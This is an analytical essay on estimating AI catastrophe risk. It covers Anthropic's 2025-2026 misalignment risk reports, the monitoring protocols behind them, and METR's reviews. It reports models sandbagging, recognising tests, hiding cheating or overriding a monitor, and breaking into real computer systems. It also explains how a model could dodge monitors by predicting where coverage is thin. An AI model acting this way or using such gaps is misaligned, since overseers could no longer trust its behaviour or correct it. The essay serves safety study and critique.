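Poor calibration takes much longer to detect when events are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 independent disasters whose true probability is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the forecaster's record would then look perfect even though every forecast was ten times too low. The same forecaster may be very good at predicting elections, which provide many outcomes to learn from.

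By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall, and that neither group's typical member beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and domain experts gave 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

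These results weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but they lend little support to the experts' high ones. Someone can foresee that AI will become good at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. Within the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

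The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard such estimates. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can supply one in only three ways.

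A forecaster can base an estimate on past cases, as a car insurer does, but those cases have to resemble the event in question. Critics find that the cases proposed for AI (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, deadly accidents) give no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, optimists point out that most predicted doomsdays, such as the Y2K computer bug, never arrived because people fixed the problems. That is some evidence that people fix problems, but the record can't include human extinction because no one would have survived to record it.

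The second way to support a probability estimate would be with a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls with size. No comparable theory links an AI model's abilities to the chance of losing control over it.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that overestimates of rare risks are practically undetectable in such a record. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They score both with a logarithmic rule, which rewards forecasters according to the probability they gave to what happened, and calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing which one is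 better.

This is too pessimistic, because they have the two forecasters predict different events, so that luck in the outcomes swamps the difference in skill. If both predict the same events, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%. With a floor of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better forecaster gains about $\varepsilon^2/4$ per event, with a variance that is also about $\varepsilon^2/4$. The number of events needed is then roughly

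$$\frac{1.645^2}{\varepsilon^2/4}\approx 108{,}000,$$

of which only about 1,100 have a true probability below 1%. Checking forecasts of rare events is therefore laborious but possible where there are a thousand of them to check. For AI catastrophe there are none, and so the objection really rests on the lack of comparable cases.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting. They mention reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. If they had to use a panel, they would choose the superforecasters, citing research in which domain experts did worse. The tournament's later results on AI favor the domain experts instead.

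### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor call the probabilities of existential risk from AI unknowable, but they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase that risk, which is itself a claim about those probabilities. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and asked why the policies shouldn't have to help in that case too.

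Another reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. The safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

$$\frac{10^9}{8\times10^{9}\times10^{6}} = 1.25\times10^{-7},$$

or 1 in 8 million. A government that turns it down as too expensive is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that. Officials who refuse to name a number have not avoided the estimate. They have only made it harder to criticise.

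This is a good reason to state probabilities, but not to believe any particular one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that with stakes this large, almost any story about extinction would justify spending $1 billion, and they do warn against such reasoning, comparing it to Pascal's wager. The calculation also requires an estimate of how much a policy changes the probability of doom, which the overall probability doesn't provide. A second reader pointed out that this change is especially hard to estimate for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so there is no clear baseline without safety work.

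They object to a developer asking a regulator to accept a forecast, such as a 3% probability of scheming. They accept that companies may use such forecasts for their own decisions, including what to test next.

### Hubinger's two statements

In September 2026, the public discovered how high some insiders' estimates are. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. But he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as the radio station Gaydio reported. (He had been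 an internal reviewer of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which called the risk from the company's deployed models "very low".)

The two statements are compatible because they are about different systems and different periods. Take some invented numbers. Today's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction before their developers replace them. There is a 40% chance that some company builds superintelligence within ten years and, if one does, a 25% chance that it kills everyone. The total for the decade is

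$$0.0001 + 0.4\times0.25 \approx 0.1,$$

and today's models account for only a thousandth of it. Someone can hold both beliefs without exaggerating the one or playing down the other.

A safety case for a present model covers one system in a stated setting for a stated time, so it needs the probability of catastrophe within that scope. The 10% estimate covers every developer's future models, under safeguards that nobody has designed yet, so a reviewer can't compare it with a risk limit for one model. The estimate also doesn't show that the present model's safety case is wrong.

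The boundary is less clear if the developer uses its present model to help build the next one. A model that can't kill anyone directly might still sabotage the safety research on its successor, so Greenblatt counts such sabotage as part of a model's risk. In that setting, a judgment of "low" risk can support a safety case only if it also covers sabotage.

A developer about to build superintelligence couldn't use the 10% either, because it would need the probability of catastrophe *given* that it goes ahead, which is 25% in the example. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, made a conditional judgement of this kind without giving a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment".

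The same article lists other well-known estimates, which are often repeated as if they measured the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes that most people would survive. According to Axios, people inside AI companies can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who means it that way should be willing to revise the estimate substantially on modest evidence, whereas an engineer who has counted 100 failures in 1,000 trials should hardly revise it at all.

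## Anthropic's misalignment risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Since October 2025, Anthropic has graded the risk that misalignment in its models leads to catastrophe, always in words. It officially adopted the word "low" in August 2026, a month before Hubinger used it to describe the risk from present models.

| Date | Main models covered | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
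| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic doesn't appear to have said what probability any of these words stands for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the August document claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), said he knew of no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". Bowman and colleagues, who wrote the first report, called it a "risk report" instead of a safety case because they weren't claiming to have met a risk level set in advance.

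The April grade shows how coarse the scale is, since the risk had risen but was still graded "very low". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the Mythos 5 system card, the document that describes the model and its tests. The summary had graded the alignment risk "low" while the main text graded it "very low", so Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later, it raised the model's grade to "low".

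If "very low" means a probability below 0.1% and "low" means 0.1% to 1%, Greenblatt's limit of 0.25% falls inside "low", and the August grade doesn't show whether Anthropic meets it. If "very low" means anything below 1%, Anthropic could have exceeded his limit while its grade was still "very low". Readers can't tell which meaning applies, and Anthropic's own staff may not all use the same one.

### The August 2026 formula

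The early reports argued from several kinds of evidence and used no formula. In the full pilot report, Anthropic (2025) drew on capability tests, alignment audits, monitoring data and experience with similar models. It found this evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less so about harm from a single action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 began with reasons to expect little misalignment, such as the behaviour of earlier models and how hard it is to produce a subtly misaligned one. It then turned to the alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Mythos Preview in April.

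Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 defines the risk as expected unmitigated catastrophic harm, meaning the average harm that remains despite safeguards. It counts only harm from misaligned computations. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. Sloppy code and honest mistakes don't count.

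Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might put too little effort into safety research or deliberately undermine it. It might leave backdoors in code for a later misaligned model, or poison that model's training data. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running without permission on Anthropic's own. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

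Within these pathways, the report separates three kinds of misalignment:

- Known misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists, for instance because it has seen examples.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment affects a wide range of inputs, so that one would expect it to show up in training or testing. A model that quietly did worse work on every safety project would be an example.
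- Unknown context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss, such as when a model edits the training code of its successor.

In simplified notation, the total risk is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} P_i H_i U_i + R_{\text{uncovered}} + R_{\text{engineered}}.$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability of one kind of misalignment, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it occurs and nothing stops it, and $U_i$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The term $R_{\text{uncovered}}$ accounts for pathways outside the list of eight, and $R_{\text{engineered}}$ accounts for misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately introduced.

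Anthropic argues for most of the factors in a series of numbered claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No grade | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low together with harm (Claim 4) | Low together with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

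Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are a sufficient list, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition, but he doesn't know how anyone would measure the terms. Giving the terms in words makes this harder because words can't be multiplied. The first row is "high" times "low" times "low", and in ordinary English "low" could mean 10% or 1%. If harm is measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe and "high" means 90%, the product is 0.9% when "low" means 10% and 0.009% when it means 1%, a hundredfold difference.

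The formula is still better than a single overall grade, because a critic can say which factor is wrong and see how the factors depend on one another.

### If a model can hide what it is doing

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Most of the other claims rely on it, though it doesn't correspond to any factor in the formula. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without leaving a readable trace, keep things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave selectively.

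To see why this matters so much, suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that a model is seriously misaligned. If the model can't hide, monitors and tests would reveal the misalignment 95% of the time. When they find nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.05}{0.1\times0.05+0.9}\approx 0.6\%.$$

If the model hides its misalignment well enough that monitors and tests would reveal it only 20% of the time, the same clean record lowers the probability to 8%. Hiding also makes the harm harder to prevent, so $P$ and $U$ rise together.

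Take some more invented numbers. If Claim 1 holds, the probability of misalignment is 0.01 and safeguards fail to prevent 0.05 of the harm. If it is false, the figures are 0.2 and 0.9. The product is 0.0005 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. With a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, the average product is

$$0.9\times0.0005+0.1\times0.18\approx0.018,$$

which is 37 times the figure that assumes Claim 1. An analyst who averages each factor separately gets 0.029 for the probability and 0.135 for the fraction, and multiplying those gives only about 0.004. Each of the two averages is correct, but the analyst has treated the factors as independent, and they are both high in the same cases. Nuclear engineers would recognise a common-cause failure.

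| Chance that Claim 1 is false | Correct product | Product of the two averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.0023 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 25% | 0.045 | 0.015 |

One would need to be about 99.7% sure of Claim 1 to keep the correct product below 0.001, which is twice its value when Claim 1 is certain. Anthropic calls strong covert capabilities "unlikely", a word few people would use for a 0.3% chance. With these numbers, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false, so further work on the other claims would hardly change the total unless it also lowered the risk in that case.

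According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though not because of the evidence presented. A model with strong covert capabilities might also sandbag the tests of them.

He objects more strongly to Claim 6, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. If misalignment is pervasive and Anthropic still doesn't know about it, oversight has already missed it many times. The fraction $U$ must therefore be conditional on those misses, and a monitor's average performance is the wrong figure to use. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" in this case and relies mainly on such misalignment being very improbable.

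The argument for that improbability, Claim 3, rests on four lines of evidence, which Anthropic assesses separately. It judges severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and also "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment. It gives a rating of "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models, and the same rating based on how it trained the current models. From the four together, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

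If the four lines of evidence are independent and each favours safety by 3 to 1, together they favour it by 81 to 1, which would lower a risk estimate of 25% to 0.4%. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the alignment assessment depends on the same assumption about the current models. If a model's ability to hide misalignment makes both of these lines worthless, the remaining two favour safety by 9 to 1, and the estimate falls only to 3.6%.

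### Twenty attempts and a monitor

Claim 5.1 gives the most detailed argument for a low $U$. A misaligned model would probably have to try many times to do catastrophic harm inside Anthropic. Many of these attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, so a monitor would probably notice at least one, and staff would then stop it.

Mowshowitz reproduces much of Anthropic's description of the monitoring. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.6, checks the output of models that reason at length before answering. It covers all such traffic from the most widely used agent software inside the company, and 5% of the rest when the models use tools. A second monitor, built on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts in a quarter of the cases where an agent might take an action with serious effects. Coverage is 0.2% for most other tool use through Anthropic's API. Further filters remove false alarms, and researchers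 read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week.

If a monitor examines a quarter of a model's attempts and recognises half of those it examines, it catches each attempt with a probability of 12.5%. The chance of catching at least one in 20 is

$$1-(1-0.125)^{20}\approx 93\%.$$

If the model makes all 20 attempts in the traffic with 0.2% coverage, the chance of catching each attempt is 0.1%, and the chance of catching at least one is 2%. The argument from repeated attempts therefore depends on the model not knowing where the monitors are. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage.

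Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and none named the ones Anthropic was worried about. This is reassuring if the models answered candidly, but a model planning to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it, so the check is only as reliable as Claim 1.

Repetition also doesn't make detection more likely if the monitor has a fixed blind spot, because it will miss the same attempt all 20 times. Both monitors are Claude models and might share blind spots with the models they watch. The later filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's evaluations they also discarded most of the real problems. Mowshowitz argues that losing real problems at random would be tolerable, since a model that kept trying would still get caught eventually, but that predictable losses would give it a way to avoid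 detection.

A member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, tested Anthropic's monitoring system by attacking it on the company's behalf. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This suggests that Anthropic knows its system well, but it also means that the worst known weaknesses were still there.

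### Models that recognise tests

The alignment assessment is useful only if models behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that its models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company admits that it measures this imperfectly. A model that recognises a test might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to avoid the dishonesty that the test requires, to get deployed or to reduce monitoring. A low score on a deception test could therefore come from an honest model, an incapable one or a deceptive one.

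In one Anthropic experiment, a model clearly behaved differently when it recognised a test. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by any means, including cheating on its tasks. The resulting model often cheated on a set of impossible programming problems. It cheated much less when the researchers presented the same problems as a test for cheating, and often explained in its reasoning that the testers wanted restraint. A copy without the extra training cheated at about the same rate in both cases. According to Mowshowitz, the trained model also often tried to hide its cheating or override its monitor if told that someone would check.

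The model wrote these explanations down, so the researchers could read them. This supports Claim 1 a little, since even a model that adjusted to the test did so openly. But Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training to a considerable extent. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave the bad parts out, which would make its reasoning a worse guide to whether it recognised a test.

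More tests would help if misaligned models occasionally mistook a test for a real situation, as the Alignment Research Center hopes a scheming model would. A cautious model could avoid this mistake, even if it couldn't identify tests accurately, by behaving well until it found one situation it was confident was real.

For this reason Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. The context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. He also expects models to change their behaviour quite suddenly at some level of ability. A model capable enough to understand what it would lose by getting caught may hold back until it expects to succeed, which could be long after it first became able to act. Anthropic also lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation. If they happen, the good behaviour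 of earlier models is weak evidence about the next one. This is less of a worry for the August report, because Anthropic describes Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, with no jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### The break-ins that Anthropic found late

During 2026, Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

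These models mistook the real world for a test. A model that reliably behaves well only when it thinks its actions are real can still do damage if someone wrongly tells it that it is in a test.

Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These included a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before Anthropic issued the February report that graded the risk "very low".

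Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is good but limited evidence that the search works. A method that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew beforehand what the four incidents looked like, so the test wasn't blind. The search left out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately.

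Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000 if each incident counts as one independent transcript. This rate is weak evidence of how often a model would sabotage its developer in ordinary work, because people had instructed these models to hack, the models took their setting for a simulation, and they ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

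Anthropic first attributed the incidents more to the setup than to the models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

The incidents are more relevant to detection. Anthropic had the transcripts but took more than six months to find the January incident. Mowshowitz points out that the company noticed the first three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. In Anthropic's defence, Claim 5.1 covers models working inside the company, not a partner's tests. Still, anyone who assumed Anthropic would promptly notice a model breaking into another organisation's systems should now be less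 sure of other assumptions about what it would notice.

In the invented example, suppose this raises the unprevented fraction from 0.05 to 0.2 if Claim 1 holds. That would raise the product in that case fourfold, from 0.0005 to 0.002, but raise the overall average by only about 7%, because most of the average already came from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. The incidents should therefore change the assessment more if it relied heavily on Claim 1.

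### "Low", although the claims implied "very low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk grade because of the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic concluded that its arguments would "likely still support" an overall grade of very low for the covered risk, but it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. It repeated this explanation in the system card for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

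Anthropic defines risk as *expected* harm, so there is good reason to raise a grade when uncertainty grows. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the probability of catastrophe is 0.05% and gives the other 10% to a probability of 2%. The average is about 0.25%. If bad news moves the weights to 80% and 20%, the average rises to 0.44%, although 0.05% is still the most likely value. The assessor should then report a higher risk, even if they still believe every claim in the argument.

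But in that case the uncertainty belongs in the calculation from the start. Anthropic applied it as a correction at the end, so readers can't tell how large the correction was or which factor it was meant to correct. Anthropic did say that it was less confident in one part of Claim 3 after the Hugging Face incident, namely that severe misalignment of the kind its researchers had deliberately trained into models would be too obvious to miss.

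Mowshowitz also found an inconsistency. Claim 8 grades the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk is a sum, so it can't be smaller than any of its terms and could never have been "very low". Anthropic could answer that Claim 8 uses "low" loosely, but only because nobody has defined the term. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium". Reading the arguments slightly lowered his confidence that the risk is low, because he had expected better ones. He viewed the report favourably overall because Anthropic had volunteered a lot of alarming information.

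He rejects Claim 7 outright. Anthropic listed eight pathways by which things could go wrong and explained how it had dealt with each. But Anthropic chose the pathways and designed safeguards with them in mind. He thinks its success with them would be good evidence about unlisted dangers only if the eight had been a surprise test, chosen after the safeguards were in place. Another part of the report has an example of an unlisted danger, the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological classifiers had been off for eleven months.

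The definition of misalignment also leaves out some dangers. In Mowshowitz's reading of the Hugging Face incident, much of the damage was incidental to what OpenAI's agents were trying to do, including corruption of the company's training process. Such corruption could affect later models as badly as deliberate sabotage. A risk report that covers only intentional harm might correctly rate that risk "low" even though the total risk from the same models was higher.

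### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports since the pilot, when it saw evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. Bowman and colleagues write that METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers both endorsed the "very low" grade but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. The report's writers largely agreed with the criticism. They thought more time might have resolved some of the remaining disagreements, but preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. The work also led Anthropic to change how it trains models, to make their written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

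In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one from February and one that Anthropic had revised by 3 March. METR (2026) also reviewed another part of the February risk report, on the danger that models automate research and make technology advance too quickly for society to handle. It published an original and an updated version of this review in May and recommended that readers consult the original.

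Anthropic argued in its risk report that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research in any field was very low. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still have been very low.

Anthropic supplied more measurements of automated research for the August report. One was CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had once solved. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 found 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company's threshold for concern, intended as an early warning, is reached when automation doubles the pace of AI progress. It judged that its models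 had sped up progress but hadn't yet doubled the pace.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold can be crossed while the risk is still low. But if a company and a reviewer with extensive access to its private data can't agree whether research is moving twice as fast, they are unlikely to agree on the probability of a catastrophe, which is much harder to measure.

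METR reviewed the misalignment section separately and less thoroughly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz summarizes METR's position on the August report in a heading as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

That agreement is less informative than it appears, because a reviewer who means 0.1% by "low" and a developer who means 3% would both sign the same sentence. Anthropic could also veto the review of the misalignment section or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. For the review of automated research, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so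 and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted parts. This arrangement is better for readers, who otherwise have to wonder whether Anthropic vetoed other reviews.

The timing is harder to fix. The August report describes the models as of 15 July. METR's two reviews came out 14 and 16 weeks after that date, by which time Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now holds a separate, much shorter review before employees begin to use a new model such as Model 2. This review consists mostly of discussion among the people responsible, and much of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model because the final one has only just finished training.

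OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases for training would have developers make the safety argument even earlier, before the model exists in its final form. Its central requirement is structured documentation, which a developer could provide using verbal grades like Anthropic's. The developer would have even less data for calculating a probability at that stage, but it could still specify in advance which monitoring results would make it stop the run.
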